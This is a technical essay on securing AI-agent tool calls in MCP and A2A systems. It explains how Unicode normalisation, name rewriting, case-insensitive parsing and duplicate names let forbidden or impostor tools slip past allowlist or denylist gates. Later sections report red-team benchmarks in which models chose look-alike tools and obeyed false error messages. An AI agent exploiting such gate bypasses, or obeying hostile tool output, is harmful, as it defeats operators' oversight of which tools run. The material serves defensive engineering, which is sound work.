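With a denylist, the test adds protection, but only against the changes it covers. For example, NFKC does not remove a space at the end of `delete_file`, so the name passes both the test and the denylist, and a dispatcher that trims names will run the forbidden tool. The test has to cover every change that a later component may make.

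### Rules that give a new result the second time

Forwarding the normalised name is safe only if later components do not change it. Many systems normalise a name more than once because each programmer wants to make sure it is done. This is harmless when the rule is idempotent, meaning that applying it again changes nothing.

Spotify learned this from two of its users. In a blog post from 2013, it described an attack from some years earlier that let anyone take over another person's account. The company allowed usernames in many alphabets, and used a function from the Python library Twisted to convert each one to a standard form. The function was supposed to be idempotent. For superscript capitals, it was not:

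```
chosen username:           ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ
after one application:     BIGBIRD
after two applications:    bigbird
```

An attacker who wanted the account `bigbird` registered the superscript name. Spotify applied the function once, got `BIGBIRD`, found that nobody had that name and created the account. The attacker then asked for a password reset. Spotify again applied the function once, so the email with the link went to the attacker. But when the attacker used the link, Spotify applied the function to `BIGBIRD` and set the new password on the account `bigbird`. (Spotify chose that name for its explanation. The account was not among the victims.)

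The users reported the flaw on Spotify's forum. The forum's manager challenged one of them to prove it, and within minutes that user had changed the password on the manager's account and added a playlist. Spotify stopped all registrations for a few hours. It then accepted a new username only if the function left it unchanged, as in the last of the four designs. That rule would also have refused `BigBird`, because the function lower-cases ordinary capitals. The permanent fix was less strict. Spotify applied the function twice and refused a name only if the second result differed from the first.

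The function's rules were written for Unicode 3.2, which didn't include the superscript letters. Under Python 2.4, the function correctly stopped with an error on such characters. After an upgrade to Python 2.5, it processed them, although nobody had changed the function. The result `BIGBIRD` suggests that the lower-casing step left the letters unchanged and the later normalising step turned them into ordinary capitals.

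A programmer can make the same mistake with tool names by lower-casing first and applying NFKC second. Python's `lower()` leaves the superscript ᴰ (U+1D30) alone, and NFKC turns it into D:

```
requested:                 ᴰelete_file
gate normalises once:      Delete_file    not on the denylist, admitted
server normalises again:   delete_file    runs
```

An exact-match allowlist refuses `Delete_file` and so prevents this attack.

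The Unicode Consortium guarantees that applying any of its normalisation forms twice gives the same result as applying it once, and points out that any sequence of the forms has the same effect as a single one. The guarantee does not cover normalisation combined with other operations. For example, if a zero-width space separates an e from its accent, NFC cannot join them. If a later step deletes the space, the e is left next to the accent and the string is no longer in NFC.

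Joining strings can cause the same problem. Two strings may each be in NFC while the joined string is not, because an accent at the start of the second can combine with the last letter of the first. A host that puts a server's name before a tool's name should therefore check the combined string as well.

### Removing text can create what the filter removes

Some filters delete a dangerous sequence instead of refusing the whole name. Suppose a filter goes through a name once and deletes every `../` it finds:

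```
received:                  ....//admin/wipe
the filter removes:          ../
result:                    ../admin/wipe
```

The filter removes the middle of the string, and the characters on either side join to form a new `../`. MITRE's *CWE-182* calls this weakness the collapse of data into an unsafe value. Its examples include a regular expression that was meant to prevent path traversal but reduced `.../...//` to `../`, and a filter for web pages that removed a script tag nested inside another.

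A filter that deletes a forbidden tool name has the same weakness:

```
received:                  deldelete_fileete_file
the filter removes:           delete_file
result:                    delete_file
```

Repeating the deletion until nothing changes would catch both examples. But the result is still a name that nobody requested, and any later cleaning step could change it again. `....//` in a tool name is probably not a typing error, so there is little reason to repair the name and run the tool.

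MITRE advises accepting only input that is known to be good, and either rejecting anything else or turning it into something acceptable. For tool names, rejection is better. MITRE also recommends against basing decisions on a resource's name if the resource can have several names. A gate that checks tool names has to base its decisions on names, but the dispatcher can make sure that each tool has only one.

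Removing invisible characters can likewise turn a disguised name back into `delete_file`. If the gate searches for the forbidden name before this removal, it checks too early, the mistake described in CWE-180.

### When two components follow different rules

Even if the gate and the dispatcher both normalise a name, they may get different results. Their programmers may have chosen different operations, or the same operation may behave differently on two machines.

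#### Unicode versions

Since Unicode 4.1, normalising a string has given the same result in every later version, provided that both versions include all its characters. Older software leaves a newer character unchanged because it doesn't know what the character means. Unicode 14 added U+A7F3, a superscript capital F that NFKC turns into an ordinary one. Python 3.10 uses Unicode 13 and Python 3.11 uses Unicode 14. Suppose the gate runs on the older version, the dispatcher runs on the newer one, and both apply NFKC and then lower-case the result:

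```
requested:                 delete_[U+A7F3]ile
gate, Unicode 13:          delete_[U+A7F3]ile    not on the denylist
dispatcher, Unicode 14:    delete_file
```

The Unicode Consortium defines a stricter process for cases like this. It stops with an error if the string contains a character that is unassigned in the software's version of Unicode, and the gate would then refuse the name. Spotify's function did much the same before the Python upgrade.

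#### Languages and white space

In Turkish, the lowercase of I is ı, without a dot. Java's `toLowerCase()` uses the computer's language settings unless the programmer specifies others. On a computer set to Turkish, it turns `DELETE_FILE` into `delete_fıle`, which doesn't match a denylist entry for `delete_file`. A dispatcher on a computer set to English then lowercases the original name to `delete_file` and runs the tool. `toLowerCase(Locale.ROOT)` gives the same result on both computers. With an allowlist, the Turkish setting is only a nuisance, because `LIST_LABELS` becomes `lıst_labels` and the gate rejects the request.

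Trimming also varies between programming languages. JavaScript's `trim()` removes U+FEFF, an invisible character that some programs put at the start of a file, but Python's `strip()` does not. If a Python gate has `delete_file` on its denylist and receives that name followed by U+FEFF, it trims the name, finds no match and lets the call through. A JavaScript dispatcher then trims the character and runs `delete_file`.

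#### Git and the file systems

The version-control program Git met this problem in 2014 with file names. Git keeps its own settings in a folder called `.git`, and some of those settings contain commands for Git to run. It refused to let a project include files in a folder with that name, since anyone who copied the project would have had their settings overwritten. But Git compared names exactly, and the file systems of Windows and Apple computers did not:

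| Folder name in the project | Why it led to `.git` |
|---|---|
| `.Git` | The file system ignored capitals |
| `git~1` | Windows used it as a short alternative name |
| `.g` U+200C `it` | Apple's HFS+ ignored certain invisible characters |
| `.Git` with a space at the end | Windows dropped the space and ignored the capital |

The release notes for Git 1.9.5 describe the first three. The flaw is CVE-2014-9390 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Hamano (2014), in *[ANNOUNCE] Git v2.2.1 (and updates to older maintenance tracks)*, announced the repair on 18 December for the current version of Git and four older release series. Typical Linux and Unix users were not at risk. But Hamano, who maintains Git, warned hosting services, including those running Linux, because their users might download a project to a Windows or Apple computer.

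Because Git's developers could not change how the file systems compared names, they added the file systems' rules to Git and made it refuse any name that one of them would treat as `.git`. According to a changelog on Launchpad, separate settings turn on the rules for Apple's HFS+ and Windows's NTFS when Git adds or copies files. Git's command for checking a whole project, `git fsck`, always applies both sets of rules, on any computer.

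If a gateway uses a denylist in front of other people's tool servers, its operator also has to anticipate how each server might change a name, and a new server may have a rule that nobody considered. With an exact-match allowlist, the operator needs to know only what each server does with the permitted names.

### Ignoring capitals in message fields

CVE-2026-27896, a flaw in MCP's software kit for Go, also arose because a component was more tolerant than the check in front of it. The flaw affected the names of message fields, such as `method` and `params`, not the names of tools. The kit accepted `Name` in place of `name` but left the field's value unchanged, so a request for `Read_File` did not become a request for `read_file`.

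The attack with two competing `name` fields is not the only one this made possible. The advisory, the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wvj2-96wp-fq3f* (2026), gives `Method` as another field name that the kit accepted. Suppose a gateway checks only messages whose `method` field contains `tools/call` and forwards everything else:

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 3,
  "Method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "delete_file" } }
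```

The gateway finds no `method` field and forwards the message without checking the tool name. The Go server treats `Method` as `method` and runs the tool. An allowlist of tool names does not help because the gateway never applies it. A gateway that refused every message it couldn't classify would have stopped the call.

Here too, the check comes before normalisation. The gateway checks the field names exactly as written, and the kit then ignores capitalisation and treats the long s and the kelvin sign as s and k.

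The behaviour came from Go's standard JSON parser. *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (2025), published by the security company Trail of Bits, had described it eight months before the advisory. The company had found services in its clients' systems that read different actions from the same message, so one service checked whether the user had permission for one action and another service carried out a different one. Its researchers called ignoring differences in capitalisation the most critical pitfall of Go's parser, because none of the other languages' default parsers they tried did this.

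According to Go's documentation, the parser gives priority to a field whose name matches exactly. Trail of Bits found that this was wrong when a message contained both an exact and an inexact match, because the parser used whichever came last. Programmers had complained about the security risk since at least 2016, but the parser had no setting to turn this off. Its option for rejecting unknown fields does not help, because the parser treats `Name` as a known field wherever it expects `name`. The second version of the parser matches field names exactly and rejects duplicates.

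Trail of Bits published a stopgap function that reads each message twice and rejects it if two field names differ only in capitalisation. It warned that the function was slow and missed some cases, such as a single field with the wrong capitalisation. The function also checks only a message's outermost fields. MCP puts the tool's name one level down, inside `params`, so the function would miss a message with both `name` and `Name` there unless a programmer extended it.

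The MCP kit's developers replaced the parser with a case-sensitive one in version 1.3.1, which introduced the flaw with null characters. Francesco Lacerenza of the security company Doyensec reported both this flaw and the original. The GitHub Advisory Database rates the severity of the second flaw at 8.2 out of 10 and the original at 7.0. Operators should therefore use version 1.4.1 or later.

A Go programmer can still introduce similar behaviour by comparing tool names with `strings.EqualFold`, which ignores case. The function also treats the long s (ſ) as an s and the kelvin sign as a k, so a gate that uses it accepts `liſt_labelſ`. If the gate ignored only ASCII case, 1,280 spellings would match the two permitted names. With `EqualFold`, 2,560 match, because each s in `list_labels` has three accepted forms instead of two.

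### Where normalising belongs

Without normalisation, an allowlist can reject a legitimate name that looks identical to an approved one. Two people may type `café_search` on different systems and get different code points, for example. The Unicode Consortium says in its FAQ that software should always compare canonically equivalent strings as equal.

Requiring ASCII, as MCP already recommends, would avoid most of the difficulty but make names harder to read for people who don't use the Latin alphabet. Spotify considered the same restriction after the attack and decided it was unattractive for a company with customers around the world. Models can also vary a name, writing `Read_File` when the server offers `read_file`, and refusing the call then stops a task the operator wanted done.

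The host can deal with all of this without letting the gate guess. It should normalise names when it registers a server's tools, before any model can call them, and use the result to look for duplicates:

```python
def key(name):
    folded = normalize("NFKC", name).casefold()
    return normalize("NFKC", folded)

seen = {}
for name in listed_names:
    k = key(name)
    if name != normalize("NFC", name):
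        reject(name)
    elif k in seen:
        reject(name, seen[k])
    else:
        seen[k] = name
```

The first test rejects a name that is not in NFC, such as `café_search` with the accent stored as a separate character. The server's owner can then correct the spelling once for everyone. The second test finds tools whose names differ only in capitals, ligatures or full-width letters. If the server offers both `read_file` and `read_ﬁle`, the host registers neither until the operator chooses one, because keeping whichever came first would make the choice depend on the order of the server's list.

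The host uses the key only to detect duplicates. The gate and the dispatcher both use the registered name exactly as the server wrote it. The host computes the key once for each name, so it does not matter whether normalising the key again would change it. The host should also reject characters unassigned in its version of Unicode, and repeat the tests whenever the server changes its tools or an update brings a new version of Unicode.

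Exact comparison then also meets the Unicode Consortium's requirement. Two canonically equivalent strings have the same NFC form, so if both are already in NFC, they have the same code points. The operator's allowlist entries must also be in NFC, which the host can check when it loads them.

If a model asks for `Read_File`, the gate can refuse the call and return an error that lists the permitted names. The model can then try again with the right spelling, at the cost of one more step. An operator who finds this too slow can let the host correct the capitals, as long as it sends the registered name and not the model's version:

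```python
PERMITTED = {
    "read_file":   "read_file",
    "list_labels": "list_labels",
}
registered = PERMITTED.get(name.lower())
if registered is None:
    refuse()
send(server_url, registered, arguments)
```

The keys on the left are lower-case versions of the permitted names, and the values on the right are the names as the server registered them. A request for `Read_File` therefore runs `read_file`, while one for `Delete_File` matches no entry. If the server had offered both `Archive` and `archive`, the duplicate test would have rejected them, so each lower-case key maps to only one tool.

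## Different naming rules, and what happens when names are rewritten

Even a host that leaves capitals and accents alone may have to change a tool's name, because model providers forbid some names that MCP permits. For example, `admin.list` is a valid MCP name, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI accepts the dot. A host might offer the tool to the model as `admin_list`, then restore the original name before calling the server.

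This kind of rewriting is harmless as long as each rewritten name maps to only one tool. If two tools get the same name, the operator may approve one and the host may run the other.

### The rules side by side

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no standard format for tool names until its November 2025 revision. The proposal for one, SEP-986, allowed names of up to 64 characters and permitted slashes, so that developers could group tools under names such as `user-profile/update`. The November changelog cites SEP-986 as the source of the new guidance, but the specification allows 128 characters and leaves the slash out of the allowed characters. The July 2026 revision keeps the same limits.

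Anthropic's *Define tools* also allows tool names of up to 128 characters, though an earlier version of the page set the limit at 64. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, which documents one of its interfaces, still gives a limit of 64.

| Rules | Longest name | Characters besides ASCII letters and digits | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-986 as accepted | 64 | Underscore, hyphen, dot, slash | Mostly recommendations |
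| MCP, November 2025 and July 2026 | 128 | Underscore, hyphen, dot | Recommendations |
| Anthropic | 128 | Underscore, hyphen | Required |
| OpenAI, Chat Completions | 64 | Underscore, hyphen | Required |

OpenAI's length limit may depend on the interface. In the forum thread *Clarifying tool name rules for MCP and OpenAI APIs*, a user reports that OpenAI rejected an MCP tool because its name had 66 characters. But ExOpenAI, a third-party library based on OpenAI's published formats, lists a limit of 128 for one type of function tool. A host that has to work with several providers should plan for names of at most 64 characters with no dots.

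SEP-986 says it has no security implications because a standard format introduces no new risks. That is reasonable for the format alone, but the proposal also recommends that servers keep old, non-conforming names as aliases for at least one major version. A tool might then be callable as both `delete file` and `delete_file`, and a denylist would need to include both names.

### What the Python kit does with a bad name

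SEP-986 suggested that MCP's software could enforce the rules when a developer registers a tool, but the official Python SDK only warns. According to Model Context Protocol's *tool_name_validation*, the SDK logs any problems with the name and adds that "Tool registration will proceed". A server can therefore register `reаd_file` with a Cyrillic а, or a name that contains a right-to-left override.

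The warning helps honest developers catch mistakes. It does little for a host's operator, because registration happens on the server, and a dishonest server owner can ignore the log or use different software. Even an honest developer may find the message confusing. When it lists the forbidden characters, it shows a zero-width space as `\u200b`, but a Cyrillic а still looks like an ordinary a. It also prints the whole name unchanged, so a line break in the name starts a new line in the log.

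A name can pass the check and still be dangerous when used as a file path. The kit accepts `..` because MCP allows dots anywhere in a name, and only warns that a leading or trailing dot may cause parsing issues. A dispatcher that uses names as file paths still has to reject `..` itself.

The kit's checking function returns true or false, so a Python host could run it on every name a server lists and reject any that fail. That would keep out names with non-ASCII characters, but `admin.list` would pass, and the host would still have to rewrite it for the model.

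### Why different names become the same

Replacing each dot with an underscore destroys information. Someone who sees only `admin_tools_list` cannot tell whether either underscore used to be a dot, so four MCP names could have produced it:

```
admin.tools.list
admin.tools_list
admin_tools.list
admin_tools_list
```

In general, a rewritten name with k underscores has 2ᵏ possible originals.

Any fixed rule that turns every MCP name into a valid name for the provider must give some different names the same result, because there are more possible MCP names than valid provider names. MCP names can use 65 different characters (52 letters, ten digits and three punctuation marks), while Anthropic's can use 64. Both can be up to 128 characters long, so there are about seven times as many possible MCP names as Anthropic names. OpenAI limits names to 64 characters in length, which raises the ratio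 to more than 10¹¹⁶.

In practice, a host only has to distinguish the tools it is connected to. It can do this by storing which tool each rewritten name belongs to, as long as it detects when two tools end up with the same rewritten name.

#### Replacing characters

Suppose that the operator has approved `admin.list` on one server, and a second server offers an unapproved tool called `admin_list`. The host presents both to the model as `admin_list`. When the model asks for that name, the result depends on how the host finds the tool. It might go through the tools in order and stop at the first match:

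```python
for server, name in tools:
    if rewrite(name) == requested:
        return server, name
```

Or it might build a table beforehand:

```python
routes = {}
for server, name in tools:
    routes[rewrite(name)] = (server, name)
return routes[requested]
```

If the approved tool is listed before the unapproved one, the first version finds the approved tool. The second finds the unapproved one, because each new entry in its table replaces any earlier entry with the same key. If the order is reversed, the results are swapped, and neither version reports a problem in either case.

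The harm depends on whether the gate checks the call before or after the host looks up the tool. If the gate checks first, against an allowlist containing the rewritten name `admin_list`, it admits the call and the unapproved tool can run. If it instead checks the server and original name after the lookup, it refuses the unapproved tool, and the collision only makes the approved tool unavailable.

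An attacker who can only send email cannot create this collision, because doing so requires control over a tool's name. But if two honest servers happen to have colliding tool names, an email could cause the model to use the name that leads to the wrong tool.

#### Shortening

A host that cuts names to 64 characters can merge two that differ only near the end:

```
export_customer_records_from_the_production_database_as_csv_file_preview
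export_customer_records_from_the_production_database_as_csv_file_then_delete
```

Both are valid MCP names, 72 and 76 characters long. Their first 64 characters, up to and including `file`, are identical, so the shortened name does not show whether the tool deletes anything.

Adding a server's name at the front makes collisions more likely because it leaves less room for the tool's own name. If the prefix and separator take up 30 characters, two tools on that server will collide when the first 34 characters of their names match. Cutting characters from the front instead keeps the endings but can remove the server's name, so tools on different servers may collide.

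Some programmers shorten the name and add a few characters of a hash of the full original. Eight hexadecimal digits make accidental collisions rare, but they have only about 4.3 billion possible values. If the hash function is fast, an attacker with a modern computer could try names automatically and find one that produces the same digits as an approved tool's name in well under an hour. A longer hash would prevent this, but the host should check for duplicates anyway.

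#### Joining a server's name to a tool's name

When two servers both have a tool called `search`, MCP recommends a way of telling them apart, such as a prefix that identifies the server. Anthropic also recommends prefixes, with `github_list_prs` as an example, because they make it clearer to the model which tool to choose. But joining two names with an underscore can produce a string that splits in more than one place:

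```
server mail          tool admin_delete    ->  mail_admin_delete
server mail_admin    tool delete          ->  mail_admin_delete
```

A host that looks for the first underscore sends both requests to `mail`. One that looks for the last underscore sends both to `mail_admin`.

Joining the server and tool names with a double underscore makes accidental collisions less likely but does not rule out collisions. The server `mail` with the tool `_send` and the server `mail_` with the tool `send` both become `mail___send`, although none of the four original names contains a double underscore.

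The boundary between the server's label and the tool's name is certain if the label cannot contain the separator. For example, if the separator is a hyphen and labels never contain one, the first hyphen in the joined name always marks the end of the label, even if the tool's name also has hyphens.

### How some products rewrite names

The agent product netclaw shows the model a cleaned-up name that consists of the server's name, a double underscore and the tool's name. According to a comment in a code change from netclaw-dev (2026), this is meant to stop Anthropic's interface from rejecting the request because of forbidden characters. Netclaw keeps the cleaned-up name in a separate field, `SanitizedName`. This is sensible if the dispatcher keeps using the original name, but a separate field does not by itself prevent two tools from having the same cleaned-up name.

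Narrative's *Invalid caller tool name* describes a stricter rule in a data platform. Narrative joins a server's alias to the tool's name with a hyphen. Customers can also declare their own tools in a request, and the platform identifies these by the lack of a hyphen. It rejects a customer's tool if the name contains a hyphen, because it could not safely determine where to send the call. The name must also fit within 64 characters, a limit Narrative attributes to Amazon's model service, Bedrock.

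Narrative's rule separates the two groups of tools before any call is made. It prevents customers from using some otherwise valid names, such as `list-labels`, but they get an error message immediately.

### When Cursor ignored the prefix

A host can give every tool a distinct name and still run the wrong one. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, tested how Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline behaved when two servers offered tools with identical names. They found this fault only in Cursor.

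Cursor added `mcp_` and the server's name to each tool, so the model saw two different names:

```
mcp_email-mcp-server_send_email
mcp_mcp-tools_send_email
```

In the experiment that Li and Gao describe in detail, the user asked the agent to send a short email. The model chose the second tool, but Cursor ran the first. Li and Gao found that Cursor always ran the first tool in its list, whichever one the model chose, because it ignored the prefix when making the call. The order came from the configuration file, so servers near the top had an advantage.

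If the first server were hostile, it would receive the recipient and text of an email meant for the other server. This attack would not require look-alike characters or instructions hidden in a description, but the user would have to install the hostile server and place it above the trusted one, which a stranger cannot easily arrange.

The fault could also affect permissions. Cursor lets users allow particular tools to run without confirmation. If it checked this permission against the prefixed name and then discarded the prefix, a user's approval of one `send_email` could let the other run without confirmation. Li and Gao did not test this.

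They reported the behaviour to Cursor, which acknowledged it but classified it as a functional issue. They do not mention a fix. Their result describes Cursor as it was in 2025 and may not apply to the current version. A user can check by connecting two harmless servers that each have a tool called `send_email`, asking for the second server's tool and seeing which server replies.

Li and Gao also found that none of the four hosts checked whether a tool chosen by the model was still on the current list. A model sometimes took the name of a removed tool from an earlier conversation, and the host tried to call it. Such a call normally fails. But if a host reuses a removed tool's name for a different tool, an old conversation could lead the model to call the new one by mistake.

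### Agents with the same name

Similar collisions occur when one agent passes work to another. Kumar (2026), in *Agent Name Collision Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied software that uses A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a description that includes the agent's name. In A2A, the name is text for people to read and need not be unique, but some host software uses it to decide where to send a request.

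Suppose a host has a trusted agent called `payments`, and a second agent with the same name joins. A request for `payments` may then go to the second agent, even though it has not broken into the trusted agent or stolen its password.

Kumar, an independent security researcher, tested seven open-source implementations from six organisations. He created two agents with the same name, asked for the trusted one and recorded which connection the software used. Six implementations used the other agent's connection. The seventh, Solace Agent Mesh, gave both agents the same address in its message system.

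| Implementation | What the agent's name becomes | Which agent gets the request |
|---|---|---|
| Google ADK for Python | Local agent name | The first match, after a warning |
| Google ADK for TypeScript | Local agent name, after normalisation | The first match |
| BeeAI Framework | Tool for handing over a task | The first match |
| UiPath LangChain | Name of a generated tool | The last one registered |
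| Mozilla Any-Agent | Name of a generated tool | The last one registered |
| AutoDev | Key in a table of connections | The last one registered |
| Solace Agent Mesh | Message address and queue | Depends on the message system's settings |

The attacker therefore needs to come first in three of these systems and last in three others. Reversing the order would only change who benefits. In Google's TypeScript kit, the two names published on the cards don't have to match, because the kit normalises them before using them locally. Different names can then become the same, much as `admin.list` and `admin_list` do.

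Two pieces of software in the tests detected the duplicate but continued. Google's Python kit issued a warning and kept both agents. Any-Agent ran with an OpenAI kit that by default also warns and keeps the last tool. Kumar argues that a warning is not a security control if the software can still use the ambiguous name, and the same objection applies to the MCP kit's warnings about bad tool names.

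#### What the attacker needs and gains

The attacker's agent must already belong to the same host or network of agents, so a stranger on the internet can't carry out this attack. The attacker must also be able to set the agent's name and get it into the winning position, and something must later use that name to select an agent. Finally, the trusted agent must be entitled to information or authority that the attacker's agent lacks. Marketplaces and partnerships between companies can meet these conditions, but a company that runs all its own agents may not.

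In the six successful diversions, the wrong agent received the request and could answer it. Kumar separately checked for more serious effects. In the connections he tested, the wrong agent did not receive any password or key specific to the trusted agent, or gain access to the trusted agent's tools. Usually the software selected the attacker's whole connection, with that connection's own settings.

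Solace is a partial exception because its messages include settings supplied by the caller, which may contain access tokens. Whether the wrong agent could receive them depends on how the operator configures the message system. In UiPath and BeeAI, the wrong agent's answer also reached a model with access to another tool, which the model then used. Kumar had scripted the model to do this, so the test shows that there is a path from the agent's answer to the tool, but not how often a real model would follow the attacker's instructions.

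#### How far the results go

The tests are good evidence that the fault exists in the versions examined. Kumar recorded which connection each program selected and published the test code and outputs so that others can repeat the work. But for UiPath and BeeAI, he kept no matching test with distinct names, which would have confirmed that the duplicate caused the wrong choice. For Google's two kits, he supplied the duplicate names by hand. Other code in those kits takes local names from Agent Cards, but he did not show that an attacker could add such a card to a real Google Cloud project.

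Kumar kept only implementations that had the fault, so six failures out of seven is not a failure rate. He also found at least six places in the A2A project's own sample code that store connections under the agents' published names. The first 100 matches in a GitHub search included the same line of code in 83 public repositories. Many of those are copies and tutorials, so the number shows that the pattern has spread but not how many working systems are vulnerable.

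He also examined seven implementations that avoided the fault:

| Implementation | What it does |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Semantic Kernel for .NET | Rejects duplicate functions |
| Microsoft Agent Framework for Python | Rejects duplicate identifiers in a workflow |
| Google ADK for Java | Uses explicit local names and rejects duplicates |
| Google ADK for Go | Uses explicit local names, and its loader rejects duplicates |
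| Strands Agents SDK for TypeScript | Rejects names that are equal before or after normalisation |
| python-a2a | Adds a suffix to later duplicates |
| Agno | Uses an identifier that the operator controls |

Google's four kits all support the same protocol, but only some of them make the mistake, so the protocol allows it without requiring it. The fix can be as small as an error message when the host loads its agents.

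### Finding the right tool after rewriting

A host can let the model use a rewritten name and keep the original for everything else. When it prepares the tools, it stores the server and original name under each rewritten name:

```python
routes = {}
for server, name in ALLOWED:
    alias = rewrite(server, name)
    if alias in routes:
        raise ConfigError(alias, routes[alias], (server, name))
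    routes[alias] = (server, name)
```

When a call arrives, the host looks up the string exactly as the model wrote it:

```python
target = routes.get(requested)
if target is None:
    refuse()
server, name = target
send(server, name, arguments)
```

The table is also an allowlist, since it contains only approved tools. If `admin.list` and `admin_list` would get the same alias, the host stops with an error that lists both names, regardless of their order. The `rewrite` function does not have to be reversible, because the host never computes the original name from the alias. The function only has to produce names that the model's provider accepts.

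The host's built-in tools belong in the same table. Otherwise, a server's `read_file` could collide with a built-in tool of that name, and which one ran would depend on which table the host checked first.

Each entry should identify the server by a label that the operator assigns and ties to the server's address. A server also reports its own name in a field called `serverInfo`. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, hosts should not rely on that name to distinguish servers, because two servers can report the same one. Kumar similarly argues that even an identifier that never changes is unsafe if an agent can claim another agent's. He recommends tying the identifier to something the host has verified, such as a configured address or signing key.

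#### Encoding names instead of storing them

Some programs have nowhere to keep a table between calls. They can use a reversible encoding, which gives every character that the provider forbids its own replacement. One possible rule writes a dot as `-d` and doubles each hyphen:

```
admin.list    ->  admin-dlist
admin-list    ->  admin--list
admin_list    ->  admin_list
```

The software can always recover the original name by reading the encoded name from left to right. However, encoded names are longer and harder for a model to read. If one exceeds the provider's length limit, the software has to reject the tool, because shortening the name would make the encoding irreversible again.

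#### Which name belongs in which allowlist

Rewriting can also confuse the people who maintain allowlists. The model's transcript shows `admin_list`, while the server and any gateway in front of it receive `admin.list`. If an administrator copies the name from the transcript into the gateway's allowlist, the gateway will block `admin.list`. If the server also has a tool called `admin_list`, the entry will permit that one instead.

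The host's log should therefore record the alias, the server and the original name together. Over HTTP, the host must put the original name in both the `Mcp-Name` header and the message body. A gateway can then check the call without access to the host's rewriting rule.

### Refusing duplicates or adding suffixes

When two tools need the same name, a host can refuse them or call the second one something else. Adding a number keeps both tools working and saves the operator from having to fix the configuration. But the number usually depends on the order in which the tools arrive. Suppose that a host connects to a calendar and a mail server, and the operator later adds a notes server at the top of the list:

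| Name shown to the model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| `search` | Calendar | Notes |
| `search_2` | Mail | Calendar |
| `search_3` | None | Mail |

An allowlist entry for `search_2` that used to permit searching the user's mail now permits searching the calendar. The entry for `search` now covers a server that the operator may not have reviewed. A model continuing an old conversation may also call `search_2` to search mail. A server can register a tool named `search_2` itself, so the host has to check the suffixed names for duplicates too.

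Kumar accepts that suffixes prevent one agent from silently replacing another, but considers them weaker than a stable identifier because suffixed names can change. Checking the server and original name after the lookup makes suffixes much safer, because an unapproved tool still cannot run. This check does not help when both tools are approved and the model picks the wrong one.

Refusing the names avoids these problems, but it lets a hostile server disable a trusted tool if the host compares every tool that its servers list. The server only has to add a tool whose name collides with the trusted one. The code above prevents this by comparing only tools that the operator has already approved. Giving each server a clear prefix also helps, because a server's tool names can then collide only with each other.

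Refusal is the better choice for a short allowlist maintained by hand, because the error appears while the operator is setting up the host and takes a minute to fix. Automatic renaming makes more sense for a host that connects to many unfamiliar servers, but the host can use each server's fixed label instead of a number that depends on the order.

Prefixes can break references between tools, because a tool's description sometimes mentions another tool by its original name. Li and Gao found an email server whose `list_emails` description included an instruction to use `mark_email_as_handled` afterwards. If the host renames that tool `mail-mark_email_as_handled`, the model may still write the shorter name. The host should not search its servers for a matching tool, because that would bring back the problem of the first match. It can refuse the call and return the permitted names, as with a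 request for `Read_File`.

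## Look-alike tools that people and models accept

An exact-match allowlist admits every name on it, including any added by mistake. In the running example, the gate compared names correctly, but an administrator had approved the wrong one by copying `reаd_file`, with a Cyrillic а, from the screen into the list.

### How an impostor gets onto the list

Software can make the same mistake without anyone reading the name. An operator who doesn't want to type dozens of names may fill the allowlist from the server's own answer to `tools/list`:

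```python
ALLOWED = {(server_url, tool["name"])
           for tool in list_tools(server_url)}
```

If this script runs once, the list contains whatever the server offered that day. If it runs at every connection, the server's owner controls the list, and the gate refuses only tools that the server doesn't offer. A safer import holds new names on a separate list until a person reviews them.

A host may also add an entry when the user clicks a button such as "Always allow". The user judges the name by how it looks, but the host stores its code points.

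Typing the names is an easy safeguard when the list is short. An English keyboard produces `read_file` with a Latin a, so the gate rejects the tool whose name contains a Cyrillic а, and the administrator learns that something is wrong.

Neither typing the name nor any rule about characters protects against a tool called `read_file_v1`. An administrator can read every character correctly and still mistake a stranger's tool for an older version of the trusted one.

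Counting spelling differences doesn't work well either. `read_file_v1` has three more characters than `read_file`, while `send_file` differs from `read_file` by only two letters, so a rule that flags `read_file_v1` also flags `send_file`. A host could instead flag any name that begins with an approved one, but this would flag legitimate tools such as `read_file_lines` along with `read_file_v1`.

### Which tool a model chooses

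The model too can mistake a similarly named tool for the genuine one if the host offers it both. Three benchmarks have tested this. *MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) added a malicious tool whose name was nearly identical to a harmless one's and ran the test 15 times on each of three hosts. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) added `_v1` to the names of genuine tools and kept their descriptions. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and kept the software around them the same, so that only the model varied. It ran each of five scenarios three times per model.

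| Test | Models | What counted as a success for the attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Desktop, GPT-4.1 in an OpenAI host, Cursor's default | The agent used the impostor | 100% on all three hosts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ten, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | The agent used the impostor and then obeyed a false error message from it | 14.62% on average, from 0% to 35% |
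| Birhan and colleagues | Nine, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | The agent called the impostor | 58.5% on average |

The rates are not comparable because the second test required the model to make two mistakes. GPT-5 scored 0%, but it obeyed a false error message only 1.31% of the time even when the hostile tool was the only one available for the task. Its score is therefore weak evidence of which name it chose.

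Results from other models give a better idea of how often a model picks the look-alike tool. Claude Sonnet 4 obeyed the message in 65.9% of cases when it had no genuine tool to choose, and in 15% when it had both. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that it picked the `_v1` tool roughly a quarter of the time when both were available. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3.1 gives about a sixth. These are rough estimates because the two tests used different sets of tasks, but both are far below 100%.

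Yang and colleagues attribute their result to the similar names. They report no comparison in which the impostor had an unrelated name, so its description or its place in the list may have contributed. They also write that Cursor seemed to choose between similar names at random, with some underlying default order, which is hard to reconcile with 15 wrong choices out of 15.

In the newest test, eight of the nine models had an attack success rate of exactly 60%, or nine runs out of 15. The ninth, the small model Llama 3.2, had a rate of 46.7%. The most likely explanation is that three of the five scenarios worked on nearly every model and the other two on none. If so, the rate depends more on the scenarios than on the models. The scoring also counts a call to the impostor tool as a success even if it does no harm. In a sample record that Birhan and colleagues published, the model called the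 impostor twice to compute a file's checksum. Both calls failed, but the attack still counted as successful.

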